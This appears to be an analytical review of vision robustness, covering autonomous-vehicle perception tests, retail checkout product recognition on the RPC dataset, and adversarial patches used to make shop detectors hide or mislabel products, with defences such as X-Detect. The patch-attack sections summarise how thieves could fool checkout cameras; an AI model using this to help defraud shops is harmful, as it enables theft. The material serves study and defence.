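Builders of automated vehicles have to state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work, such as roads, speeds and weather. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* compares five object detectors to look for the limits of this domain. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph in 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, and then in another 1,056, some of them harsher. The car didn't respond to what the detectors found, so this was not a closed-loop test.

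At each distance, the researchers calculated the mean of the five confidence scores and their standard deviation, to measure how much the scores disagreed. They counted a condition as safe if the mean reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and then stayed at or above that level. Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, the mean didn't pass 0.75 until the car was 13.55 metres away. At 30 mph, a car with a one-second reaction time travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake.

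The figure of 25.55 metres applies to dry asphalt. The researchers' formula gives 50.72 metres for a wet road, but they also used the dry figure to judge the rain scenarios, which makes rain look less dangerous than it is.

Disagreement is a poor proxy for error because it disappears when every detector fails. If $k$ of the five detectors give the sign a score of 1 and the others give it 0, the standard deviation is

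$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{5}\left(1 - \tfrac{k}{5}\right)}$$

This measure of disagreement is 0.49 when two or three of the five detectors find the sign, and zero when all five or none do. In a test on a real road, a person stood partly in front of a stop sign while the car approached at 25 mph. None of the detectors found the sign until the car was 19 metres away, its stopping distance, so disagreement was zero until then. Disagreement was more useful at 10 mph, where it rose sharply at about 10 metres as the mean score fell from 0.85 to 0.15.

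The researchers recognise the problem and treat a low mean with low disagreement as evidence of systemic failure. An evaluator can do this because they know that the sign is there. On the road, five detectors that all miss a sign give the same reading as five detectors on an empty street. These five had also trained on the same photographs, which makes them more likely to miss the same signs. Low disagreement therefore does not justify adding a condition to the operational design domain, although high disagreement is a good reason to investigate one.

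### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't pick out a pedestrian against the sun. Manufacturers following it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no minimum mAP and prescribes no list of image corruptions. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which fall under cybersecurity standards, so different teams may handle mud on a stop sign and an adversarial sticker on the same sign.

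ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and test data, and an argument linking the evidence to the vehicle's safety. A fog benchmark can contribute evidence, but someone still has to show how a 10-point drop in mAP affects stopping distances.

Neither document is a law. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping in countries that apply it, uses a competent and careful human driver as its standard for avoiding collisions and includes track and road tests. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles accept simulation if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. The United States has relied largely on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles and on crash reports afterwards. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator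 between July 2021 and May 2024. It is unclear from that total how many crashes involved perception errors or how far the vehicles drove.

### Failures on public roads and the limits of simulators

Individual investigations are more informative. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so a test that counted missed objects would have recorded a success. At about 44 mph, the car was then some 110 metres away, about twice the 56 metres that the formula above gives for hard braking. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each change discarded the history of her movement, and the system never correctly predicted her path.

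Later recalls describe similar failures. In 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco because it predicted the movement of the rear section from that of the front section, which it could no longer see. That year, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart, after misjudging how it would move while a tow truck pulled it at an odd angle. Detection in poor visibility also matters. In 2024, the US regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

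Critics of simulation can point out that nobody would have thought to include that pickup truck. CARLA's images are also not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras show no motion blur at speed. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) generates realistic images, which reduces the visual problem but doesn't supply the missing scenarios. It finds that two driving models that pass in normal traffic do much worse when nearby vehicles behave adversarially.

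Gerstenecker and colleagues say that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. It is not necessary for a system trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because the simulated images look wrong. Simulator tests are more convincing when engineers compare two runs that differ in one respect, as with the altered and ordinary cones, and when they start from a failure that has already happened. Once engineers know about the articulated bus, they can simulate it at hundreds of angles and speeds without putting anyone at risk.

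## Recognising products at a checkout

A car's camera photographs a stop sign many times as the car approaches, but a camera above a shop counter may take only one picture, and the shop charges the customer for whatever the software finds in it. *RPC* (Wei, Cui and colleagues, 2019) defines the software's task as counting each product in a photo of the counter, given a list of the products the shop sells. The count is zero for any product that isn't in the photo. The checkout then uses a price list to turn the counts into a bill.

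### Why counters are difficult

Wei and colleagues consider it impractical for a real shop to train such a system on thousands of labelled photos of full counters, because there are too many combinations of products and the stock keeps changing. Photographing each product alone is cheaper, and every branch can reuse the photos. But the detector then learns from tidy pictures of single products and has to work on a crowded counter. Researchers call this kind of mismatch a domain shift.

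Ordinary shop conditions can also make products hard to recognise. Packets of two flavours of the same crisps may differ only in a strip of colour. A bottle can lie with its label facing down, and a large box can hide most of a small one. When a manufacturer redesigns a package, the old training photos are out of date.

### The RPC dataset

Most work on this task has used the Retail Product Checkout (RPC) dataset, which covers 200 packaged products in 17 groups, such as instant noodles, drinks and tissues. For the single-product photos, Wei and colleagues put each product on a turntable and photographed it with four cameras every 9 degrees, which gave 160 views. They did this twice for boxes and bags, to capture both sides, and took 53,739 photos in total.

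They also took 30,000 checkout photos. For each one, they placed a random selection of products on a white board 80 centimetres square and photographed it from above. There are 10,000 photos at each of three clutter levels:

| Clutter level | Different products | Items | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3–5 | 3–10 | 7.15 |
| Medium | 5–8 | 10–15 | 12.30 |
| Hard | 8–10 | 15–20 | 17.35 |

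Wei and colleagues reserved 24,000 of the checkout photos for testing. The other 6,000 form a validation set, which developers normally use to check and adjust a system before the final test.

### Scoring a shopping list

The basic quantity is the counting error for one photo. If $P_{i,k}$ is the number of items of product $k$ that the system reports in photo $i$, and $G_{i,k}$ is the true number, the error is

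$$CD_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |P_{i,k} - G_{i,k}|$$

where $K$ is the number of products. Checkout accuracy (cAcc) is the share of photos for which $CD_i$ is zero, so that the whole list is right. Average counting distance (ACD) is the mean of $CD_i$ over all photos.

Two further measures give every product equal weight, however often it appears. Mean category counting distance (mCCD) divides each product's counting errors by the true number of items of that product. Mean category intersection over union (mCIoU) applies the idea of overlapping boxes to counts:

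$$\mathrm{mCCD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_i |P_{i,k}-G_{i,k}|}{\sum_i G_{i,k}} \qquad \mathrm{mCIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_i \min(G_{i,k},P_{i,k})}{\sum_i \max(G_{i,k},P_{i,k})}$$

Suppose a shop sells only four products, and the system misses a customer's milk and counts the crisps twice.

| Product | In the basket | On the bill | Counting error | Smaller count ÷ larger |
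|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Crisps | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Milk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chocolate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For this basket alone, cAcc is 0, ACD is 2, mCCD is 0.5 and mCIoU is 0.625. The bill lists the correct total of five items, so counting them would not reveal the mistake.

Suppose ten customers buy the same basket and the system makes no other errors. Then cAcc is 90 per cent, ACD is 0.2, mCCD is 0.05 and mCIoU is 0.952. If the missed milk and the extra crisps were in different baskets, cAcc would drop to 80 per cent but the other three measures wouldn't change. A shop that has to deal with each complaint separately should therefore look at cAcc first.

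None of the four measures includes prices. A system that misses a €20 bottle of wine and counts a €1 packet of gum twice costs the shop €19, but it gets the same scores as one that makes those mistakes with milk and crisps.

### The 2019 baselines

Wei and colleagues tested how well a standard detector could learn from single-product photos. They first trained it on the photos directly. Then they cut out the products and pasted them together into artificial images of counters, keeping at least half of each product visible. Finally, they used CycleGAN, a network that converts images from one style to another, to give these images the lighting and shadows of real counters. The table gives cAcc at each clutter level, with the ordinary detection score, mAP at 50 per cent overlap, in the last column.

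| Training images | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single products | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.83% |
| Pasted counters | 18.49% | 6.54% | 2.91% | 9.27% | 80.66% |
| Restyled counters | 63.19% | 43.02% | 31.01% | 45.60% | 95.50% |
| Pasted and restyled | 73.17% | 54.69% | 42.48% | 56.68% | 96.57% |

At every clutter level, the detector trained on single products made more counting errors than there were items on the board, so its ACD was worse than that of a system that always returned an empty list.

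The last row has an mAP of almost 97 per cent, yet more than four bills in ten were wrong. Most of this gap comes from multiplying the per-item accuracy across all the items in a photo, as in the earlier example of a 12-item basket. If errors are independent, a cAcc of 56.68 per cent with an average of 12.26 items per photo corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent on each item.

The same calculation gives an accuracy per item of 95.7 per cent at the easy clutter level and 95.2 per cent at both the medium and hard levels. For this detector, then, the hard photos were hard mainly because they contained more items. Clutter and products hiding one another seem to have made each item only slightly harder to recognise, although Wei and colleagues give them as the reasons fuller boards are difficult.

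mAP also differs from cAcc because it covers all score thresholds, whereas a bill depends on one. The two can even move in opposite directions. Li, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Data Priming Network for Automatic Check-Out*, improved a detector's cAcc from 70.80 to 77.91 per cent with a change that lowered its mAP@50 from 97.93 to 97.74. Someone choosing between the two versions by mAP would have picked the one that got more bills wrong.

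### What raised the scores

Li and colleagues reached 80.51 per cent in the same year without labelling any real counters. They noticed that many of the pasted images were physically implausible, such as bags of crisps standing on edge, so they discarded any view in which the product's outline covered less than 45 per cent of its area in the largest view. In a comparison using only restyled images, this step alone raised cAcc from 60.98 to 70.80 per cent.

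They then trained the network on unlabelled checkout photos. One part of the network estimated the total number of items while another detected them individually. If the total matched the number of confident detections, the researchers kept the photo and trained the network on its own answers. These answers were correct for 90.7 per cent of the photos they kept. When they relied on the detections alone, only about 65 per cent were correct and the extra training slightly reduced accuracy.

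A shop could do the same with photos of its own counter. But Li and colleagues took the unlabelled photos from the test set, so they tested a system that had already adapted to the test counter.

Later systems trained on labelled photos of counters. Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Automatic Check-Out via Prototype-based Classifier Learning from Single-Product Exemplars*, used the 6,000 validation photos and reached 86.69 per cent, or 92.05 per cent with a stronger detector. For each product, their method averages a network's descriptions of eight single-product photos and derives from the average a rule for recognising that product on the counter. Much of their reported 6-point improvement on Li and colleagues came from the labels, since a plain detector trained on the same labelled photos scored 82.87 per cent, which already beats the earlier method.

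The highest result on RPC among these systems is 97.62 per cent, from the 2025 paper *Edge-Embedded Multi-Feature Fusion Network for Automatic Checkout*. Its detector, E2MF2Net, first trains on 46,000 artificial counters and then on the 6,000 real ones. The paper reports what happened as its designers added each part:

| System | cAcc, all photos | cAcc, hard photos |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on 6,000 real counters | 93.93% | 90.80% |
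| + artificial counters | 94.25% | 91.31% |
| + module that sharpens the edges of objects | 96.49% | 95.08% |
| + module that combines fine and coarse detail | 97.62% | 96.52% |

Artificial counters made the difference between almost total failure and moderate success in 2019, but here they add only 0.32 points. About 26 of the 41 points between the best 2019 baseline and E2MF2Net are already present in Chen and colleagues' plain detector, which is similar to the one Wei and colleagues used but had labelled counters to learn from. A newer network accounts for roughly another 11. (These are comparisons between papers with different training settings, so the split is approximate.)

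The progress therefore reflects an easier test as well as better systems. The training and test photos now show the same products on the same white board. *Enhanced Self-Checkout System for Retail Based on Improved YOLOv10* (2024) goes further and uses only the checkout photos for training, on the grounds that training images should match the place where the system will work. This is sensible if a shop can label enough photos, but the 6,000 validation photos contain 73,602 labelled items, or about 368 per product. At that rate, a supermarket with 30,000 products would need about 11 million labels.

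E2MF2Net's results imply about one error per 500 items at every clutter level. For DPSNet, an older system in the same comparison, the implied error rate per item rises from 0.4 per cent on easy photos to 0.9 per cent on hard ones, so clutter made its task harder. The two systems have similar mAP@50 scores, 99.34 and 99.02 per cent, but DPSNet gets 9.26 per cent of bills wrong and E2MF2Net 2.38 per cent.

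### Products the system has never seen

A shop's stock changes every week, but the RPC dataset has a fixed set of 200 products. To imitate changing stock, the E2MF2Net researchers trained on 183 of them and held out the other 17.

| System | 183 products, all known | 200 products, 17 unknown | 200 products, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IncreACO | 78.76% | 47.53% | 74.3% |
| PLACO | 89.25% | 47.35% | 87.39% |
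| DEGNet | 91.97% | 50.86% | 91.35% |
| E2MF2Net | 97.01% | 53.42% | 96.59% |

The scores in the middle column mostly reflect how many baskets contain a new product, rather than how well each system copes with one. A system can't put a product it has never learned on the bill, so every such basket fails. *SKU-Patch* (2023), which divided RPC in a similar way, found that 15,333 of the 30,000 checkout photos contained none of its 20 unseen products. With 17 unseen products, about 57 per cent of the photos should contain none of them, and even a system that made no mistakes on familiar products could not score much higher than that. This explains why the four systems are within about 6 points of one another in the middle column, though they were 18 points apart on familiar products.

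The last column is more useful to a shop. After retraining with examples of the 17 products, E2MF2Net came within half a point of its original accuracy. The researchers also kept the training data for the old products, which helps prevent a network from forgetting them. In *IncreACO*, Yang aimed to add products with much less training, but its accuracy in the table is lower at every stage.

If the software compares each item with a catalogue of pictures or descriptions, a shop can add a product by adding a catalogue entry, without retraining. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) tests this approach with 5,043 photos of products in real settings and a catalogue of 2,155 products. The table compares the paper's specialised model with Gemini-Embedding-2, a general-purpose model, in four categories.

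| Category | Specialised model, first match correct | General model, first match correct | Specialised model, correct product in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose cleaners | 91.26% | 78.69% | 100.00% |
| Allergy remedies | 82.50% | 51.00% | 93.50% |
| Painkillers | 60.98% | 15.24% | 88.41% |
| Motor oil | 51.50% | 52.50% | 86.50% |

Painkillers and motor oils are probably hard to recognise because packages from one brand can look almost identical apart from the strength, grade or quantity. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in matching photos with written descriptions. The right product was among the first five results in 94.5 per cent of cases, but accuracy was 17.5 per cent lower when only the first result counted.

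A checkout has to use the first result. Even with 91.26 per cent accuracy per item, it would bill only a third of 12-item baskets correctly if errors were independent. Matching against a catalogue makes it easy to add products, but these results are far below those of trained detectors on RPC, which has a much smaller, fixed set of products.

### What RPC leaves out

All of RPC's products are packaged, but shops also sell loose apples, whose price may depend on their variety, which is hard to see, and their weight, which a photo doesn't show. Wei and colleagues mention an older fruit and vegetable dataset on which the error rate was already below 2 per cent. That dataset has only 15 kinds of produce, so the result is weak evidence of how well a system would work in a shop that sells eight varieties of apple in translucent bags.

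RPC also consists of still photos of products that nobody is touching. In *PRISM* (2025), cameras on a shopping cart recorded products as people dropped them in, and software compared the recordings with six reference photos per product. CLIP, a widely used general model that links images and text, ranked the right product first in only 17.04 per cent of cases. LongCLIP, a related model, did so in 36.75 per cent. These models had no special training for shops, so the figures show how difficult the images are rather than what a purpose-built system could do.

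In video, the software must also count an item only once even though it appears in many frames. *DeepACO* describes a system that follows products along a conveyor belt, where they hide one another and blur as they move. The system scored an F1 of 0.4783 in a 2022 competition, placing in the top two. This result can't be compared directly with cAcc, but it suggests that software that scores well on still photos would not necessarily score well on video. People also tend to hold a product in particular ways, so some sides face the camera more often than others. *Training with Product Digital Twins for AutoRetail Checkout* (2023) uses 3D models of products to estimate this bias in viewing angles and to generate training images that resemble the real scene.

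Where there is no counter, as in a vending cabinet or a shop that tracks its customers, the system has to work out who took what and whether they put it back. *A Dual-Camera Edge Sensing Framework with Zone-Aware Multi-Object Tracking*, which describes a vending cabinet, points out that RPC covers checkout images but not the movements that make up a purchase. Shelves also look different from counters. When the E2MF2Net researchers trained and tested their detector on photos of densely packed shelves, its mAP@50 was 64.5 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for a detector designed for shelves.

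At a self-checkout, the barcode scanner identifies the product, and a camera can check whether the customer forgot to scan something. In 2025, the British supermarket chain Tesco introduced a camera system at some self-checkouts that shows customers a video of the missed scan. The RPC dataset can't be used to test this task, because false alarms matter much more when missed scans are rare. Suppose customers fail to scan 10 of 1,000 items, and the system detects 9 of these but also raises an alarm for 2 per cent of the correctly scanned items. It would raise about 29 alarms, about 20 of them for items the customer had scanned correctly.

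### Checkouts in real shops

Builders of real checkouts can simplify the scene before photographing it. In *ARC*, Bukhari, Amin and colleagues (2021) put a conveyor belt under a hood with its own lights, which keep the lighting constant. The belt carries one item at a time and stops while a webcam photographs it, which prevents clutter and motion blur. Their small network recognised 95.24 per cent of validation images of 100 products. At that accuracy, the checkout would bill only 56 per cent of 12-item baskets correctly, but better networks are now available and the hood would help them too.

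Other sensors can detect what the camera misses. Bukhari and colleagues describe a Panasonic checkout that reads radio tags on the products and works even when one item hides another. *A Survey of Challenges and Sensing Technologies in Autonomous Retail Systems* (2025) cites work on radio tags and on identifying a container's contents from its vibrations.

Amazon's Just Walk Out, which lets customers leave without going through a checkout, combines cameras with weight sensors in the shelves. Other companies run shops with it, and VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reports a recent installation. A weight sensor can distinguish a 500-gram jar from a 250-gram one, but not two flavours of the same yoghurt, which are also the products a camera is most likely to confuse.

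People check some purchases in shops that use Amazon's Just Walk Out system. In 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales had needed human review in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said its staff mainly label video to improve the system and check only a small minority of shopping visits. The share of correct bills in these shops therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the cameras and other sensors.

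When people review the bills that the software marks as doubtful, a robustness test also needs to count the errors it fails to mark, because cAcc reflects only the total number of errors. Suppose the software gets 90 of 100 bills right and marks 8 of the 10 wrong ones as doubtful. If reviewers correct those 8, 98 customers pay the right amount. Then a manufacturer redesigns a popular package, and the software mistakes it for another product on 10 more bills without marking them as doubtful. The reviewers never see these bills, so the number of correct bills falls to 88. If the software had marked the new errors, 98 customers would still have paid the right amount, but the reviewers would have had 18 bills to correct instead of 8.

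## Adversarial patches in automated shops

Redesigned packages and hidden labels cause accidental billing errors, but some customers may want the bill to be wrong. They can choose and handle the products before the camera records them, stickers are normal in a shop, and they profit directly if the bill is too low.

### What each attack does to the bill

Suppose a customer puts a €20 bottle of wine and a €2 carton of milk on the counter, and a patch works as intended.

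| Attack | Software reports | Bill | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wine, milk | €22 | – |
| Hiding the wine | Milk | €2 | €20 |
| Altering the wine into milk | Milk, milk | €4 | €18 |
| Making a second carton of milk appear | Wine, milk, milk | €24 | −€2 |

A hiding attack saves the attacker the most money but leaves the bill one item short, which a scale or a separate count of the items could reveal. An altering attack keeps the count right, and a scale can detect it only if the two products differ enough in weight. An appearing attack costs the customer money, so it suits someone who wants to harm the shop or other shoppers. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, call this a "creating" attack and list false stock records and unintended discounts among its possible effects.

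The effect of hiding an item from the software also depends on where the camera points. If it watches a counter, the shop doesn't charge for the hidden item. If it watches a shelf and the software bills customers for whatever disappears, hiding an item that is still on the shelf could add it to somebody's bill.

### One patch for every product

Computing a new patch for each product would take a thief a lot of work. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a single patch that would work on all 200 products in the RPC dataset. Image networks depend heavily on texture, so the researchers blended the textures from 200 photos that the network had labelled wrongly or with low confidence into one image, and kept the parts that most influenced the network's output. Starting from these ambiguous textures, they adjusted the patch to make the network mislabel as many products as possible.

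The network named the right product in only 5.42 per cent of cases with the patch in the picture, compared with 19.78 to 38.89 per cent for three earlier attacks. The ambiguous textures accounted for much of this improvement, as accuracy fell only to 17.67 per cent when the researchers started from a plain white square instead. A patch computed with 100 of the products also reduced accuracy on the other 100, to 7.23 per cent.

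All of these results are white-box. When Liu and colleagues tested the patch on networks it was not designed for, accuracy was 22.24 per cent on ResNet-101, a close relative of the original network, but 73.72 per cent on VGG-16, which has a different design. Accuracy on VGG-16 was about the same (73.82 per cent) with the patch that Brown and colleagues published in 2017. Wang, Liu and colleagues later tried to make patches transfer better between networks by also disrupting the parts of an image that different networks tend to focus on (*Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Checkout Using Perceptual and Attentional Bias*, 2022).

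For a physical test, Liu and colleagues photographed four products from five angles and four distances, 80 pictures in all, and submitted them to the shopping platforms Taobao and JD. Without patches, Taobao recognised the product in every picture and JD in 95 per cent. With printed patches on the products, Taobao's rate fell to 56.25 per cent and JD's to 55 per cent. The physical test had no control patch, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the patches' pattern.

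The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its networks are old. It also never tested a checkout. The platforms had to recognise one product at a time, without counting the items in a basket or calculating a bill. One of them mistook a carton of milk for decorations, and the other mistook a plastic cup for aluminium foil. Such a mistake helps a thief only if the wrong product is cheaper than the real one. A universal patch pushes the network away from the right answer but doesn't control which wrong answer it gives, so a customer who uses it on a cheap product may well be charged more.

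### A test shelf with a camera

Na and colleagues used a setup closer to a real shop, with products on a shelf in front of a webcam. They trained detectors to recognise 21 snacks and 10 kinds of fruit, using realistic replicas instead of real fruit. They computed and printed separate patches for hiding, appearing and altering attacks. For each combination of product and patch, they recorded 150 consecutive frames, about five seconds of video at the camera's full speed.

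They count an appearing or altering attack as successful only if the detector reports the specific product the attacker intended. The table gives the average share of frames in which the attacks on YOLO v5 succeeded.

| Attack | Snacks | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Appearing | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Altering | 10.1% | 10.2% |

Altering is the hardest because the patch has to suppress the right label and also raise the score of one particular wrong label, usually from near zero. But the 10 per cent success rate understates what a thief would gain. In most of the failed attempts, the detector also reported the original product less often, and a thief who wanted to pay for milk instead of wine also benefits if the wine is left off the bill.

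Success rates also varied widely between products. In digital tests, altering succeeded in up to 52.6 per cent of cases for the most vulnerable snack target and 59.3 per cent for the most vulnerable fruit, while other targets hardly ever worked. The easy targets were similar for both detectors tested. Because an attacker can look for an easy target, a shop should find out which of its cheap products are easy targets, since a thief would want those on the bill, rather than rely on the average over all targets.

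Na and colleagues introduced a second measure, which compares the size and position of the detector's box with those of the real product, because a box of implausible size could reveal an attack. In the digital appearing attacks, the overlap with a realistic box was only about 0.2. A patch on an empty background typically produced a box no bigger than the patch itself. A camera fixed above a counter is always about the same distance from the products, so software could reject a box that is far too small for the product detected.

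### How much a plain sticker does

As a control, Na and colleagues also covered products with patches of random noise that were not designed to mislead. This control is the most useful part of the study for an evaluator. The next table shows how often each kind of patch hid products in the digital tests. One of the two adversarial patches was computed starting from a grey square, and the other from random pixels.

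| Detector and products | Noise | Grey start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5, snacks | 33.6% | 91.1% | 90.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, snacks | 65.7% | 73.7% | 81.5% |
| YOLO v5, fruit | 39.4% | 95.1% | 90.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, fruit | 70.4% | 92.2% | 90.8% |

Against Faster R-CNN, noise alone hid 65.7 per cent of the snacks and the grey-start patch hid 73.7 per cent. The pattern added only 8 percentage points, compared with 57 against YOLO v5, so most of the effect against Faster R-CNN came from covering the product.

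In the physical test, which used YOLO v5, noise patches had almost no effect. They prevented correct recognition in only four of 150 frames for a snack and two of 150 for a fruit. Covering part of the product therefore probably contributed little to the 69.1 per cent result for hiding snacks, although the test included only one control product per dataset.

"Hidden" may also be too strong a word for some of these cases. As written, the formula for the hiding measure subtracts the correct detections from the number of products, so a product that the detector mislabelled would count as hidden. This seems to have happened often with Faster R-CNN. The grey-start patch hid 73.7 per cent of the snacks by the hiding measure but removed only about 40 per cent of the area of their boxes by the box measure, so many of those snacks apparently still had a box, with the wrong label or a low score. A checkout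 that accepted the wrong label would still have charged something for the snack.

### Attackers who don't have the shop's network

Shoppers normally have no access to the checkout software. To simulate this, Na and colleagues computed patches on Faster R-CNN and tested them digitally against YOLO v5. The hiding attack still succeeded for about 50 per cent of the snacks, but noise alone had hidden 33.6 per cent, so the pattern added only about 16 percentage points. The appearing attack succeeded in about 1 per cent of cases and the altering attack in half a per cent.

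The attacks worked better when the attacker could copy the shop's detector. The researchers ran their photos through the detector they were attacking, used its answers to train a detector of their own, and computed the patches on the copy. Hiding rose to as much as 71.7 per cent for snacks, appearing to 11.6 and altering to 5.8. This attack would be hard to carry out in a real shop. The snack dataset has 1,676 training photos, and the researchers trained the copy on the boxes that the original drew in them. A customer sees only the bill and would have to check out a great many baskets to collect that much information. The copy was also a larger version of the same YOLO design, and a real attacker would have to guess which design the shop used.

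In *X-Detect*, Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) used printed patches and obtained much higher transfer rates for altering attacks. They fitted a shopping cart with two webcams and trained detectors on 20 supermarket products. They then made 17 patches, stuck them on expensive products and recorded 1,700 videos of people putting these products in the cart.

| What the attacker knew about the cart's detector | Attacks that worked |
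|---|---|
| Everything | 80% |
| Its design, but not its learned parameters | 74% |
| Only the general type of detector | 33% |
| Nothing | 28% |

The success rates reported by Na and colleagues (half a per cent) and Hofman and colleagues (28 per cent) differ partly because the two teams defined success differently. Na and colleagues counted an attack only if the system identified the item as one particular wrong product, whereas Hofman and colleagues also accepted any product from a chosen group, such as cheap ones, which is closer to what a thief wants. Hofman and colleagues also used fewer products and different detectors, so the size of the gap means little.

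The result in the second row is more worrying for shops than the one in the last. When the researchers retrained the same design on the same photos, changing only the random starting values, the patches worked almost as well as before. Many companies build on the same few public detectors. An attacker who knew which one a shop used and could photograph the shop's products under similar conditions might not need access to the shop's copy.

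### An alarm for patches

Hofman and colleagues mainly set out to test a defence called X-Detect. A patch works on a particular network that processes images in a particular way, so X-Detect identifies the product again by other means and raises an alarm if the two results differ.

One of its two parts cuts the product out of the picture and removes the background. It then looks for small distinctive details, such as corners in the lettering, and compares them with ten reference photos of each product. It identifies the product by a vote among the seven closest matches. The other part makes several altered copies of the picture, including blurred, sharpened and darkened ones, and runs the cart's own detector on each. It adds up the scores for each product and picks the product with the highest total.

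X-Detect can use either part alone or both together. The "combined vote" adds the scores of the two parts, while the "two-step check" runs the second part first, then runs the first part only if the second raises an alarm. Hofman and colleagues tested all four versions on the videos of successful attacks and an equal number of videos without patches. The last column below converts the false alarm rate for unfamiliar detectors into the share of honest customers' 12-item baskets with at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms are independent.

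| Version | Caught / false alarms, attacker knows everything | Caught / false alarms, attacker knows nothing | Honest baskets with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching details | 98% / 30% | 95% / 31% | 99% |
| Altered copies | 89% / 7% | 77% / 7% | 58% |
| Combined vote | 92% / 0% | 85% / 4% | 39% |
| Two-step check | 88% / 0% | 75% / 2% | 22% |

The paper highlights that X-Detect raised no false alarms, which is true of the two combined versions in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, their false alarm rates were 4 and 2 per cent, even though these videos contained no patches. The difference came from the cart's detector, which the researchers changed, while keeping the same patches, to simulate an attacker who knew nothing about the system. A shop's false alarm rate therefore depends on the detector it uses. Even zero alarms in 1,700 videos would be compatible with a true rate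 of almost 0.2 per cent, or about one honest basket in 50 if each basket holds ten items.

Hofman and colleagues suggest that a company that cares most about revenue might choose the detail-matching part alone or the combined vote. Detail matching alone would wrongly flag practically every customer who did a weekly shop. The researchers do take false accusations seriously, and X-Detect shows staff the matching details or altered pictures behind each alarm so they can judge for themselves. Two earlier defences, which had learned from examples of known patches, did far worse, catching 13 and 40 per cent of the attacks when the attacker knew everything about the detector. *A Unified, Resilient, and Explainable Adversarial Patch Detector* describes a detector for vision networks in general that, like X-Detect, is meant to provide explanations and protect against unfamiliar patches.

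These detection rates cover only successful attacks, so the share of all attempts that end in theft is smaller than the miss rate suggests. If the attacker knows everything about the cart's detector, 80 per cent of attacks succeed and the combined vote misses 8 per cent of those, so 6.4 per cent of attempts end in theft. If the attacker knows nothing about the detector, 28 per cent succeed and the vote misses 15 per cent of those, or 4.2 per cent of attempts.

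Attackers may also know about X-Detect. Hofman and colleagues tried to compute patches that would fool the cart and X-Detect at once, but the computation never converged on a working patch. When they made the task easier by assuming weaker settings for X-Detect, the patches against the combined system fooled the cart in 53 per cent of attempts, and the combined vote caught 95 per cent of those. They conclude that X-Detect cannot be evaded.

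The numbers don't support that conclusion. An attacker who knows about the alarm can always ignore it and use an ordinary patch, so a well-designed attack that takes the alarm into account should succeed at least as often as the ordinary one. Here it got past both the cart and the alarm in 2.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 6.4 per cent for the ordinary attack. The researchers had evidently not found the best attack available, and someone else might find a better one.

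A more serious gap for shops is that X-Detect has no label to check when an attack hides the product from the detector. Such an attack also saves the thief the full price. All the attacks in the test left a box around the product and changed only its label.

### Why a thief might not bother

Gilmer and colleagues' point that there are simpler ways to defeat a stop sign also applies to shops, where hiding the wine in a coat pocket is easier than computing a patch. *Self Checkout*, a guide to types of loss from the industry group ECR Retail Loss, includes barcode switching, in which the customer scans the code of a cheaper product. Knowledge at Wharton says customers already use fake barcodes and the codes of cheaper products, and cites a survey in which 15 per cent of self-checkout users admitted stealing.

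A 2026 study led by Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, measured what shops lose by such simple means. It covered 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. Losses rose by an average of 22 per cent in the first year after a store introduced self-checkouts. Customers failed to scan something in 1 to 4.8 per cent of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50, and picked the wrong product from the screen in about 0.2 per cent, at €1.50. Customers left without paying for anything much less often, but this cost €88 each time.

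That comes to €25 to €120 in missed scans and about €3 in wrong selections per 1,000 transactions. A few retailers told ECR Retail Loss that customers leaving without paying cost them 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of self-checkout sales. If the average basket is worth €20, this adds €60 to €140.

Nobody knows how much of this is theft. Retailers in Hopkins's study gave estimates from 6 to 80 per cent. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer, a trade magazine, that ordinary people making everyday mistakes cause most of it, and more than 80 per cent of customers corrected themselves when the screen prompted them to check an item. Neither Na and colleagues nor Hofman and colleagues report a thief using an adversarial patch in a real shop.

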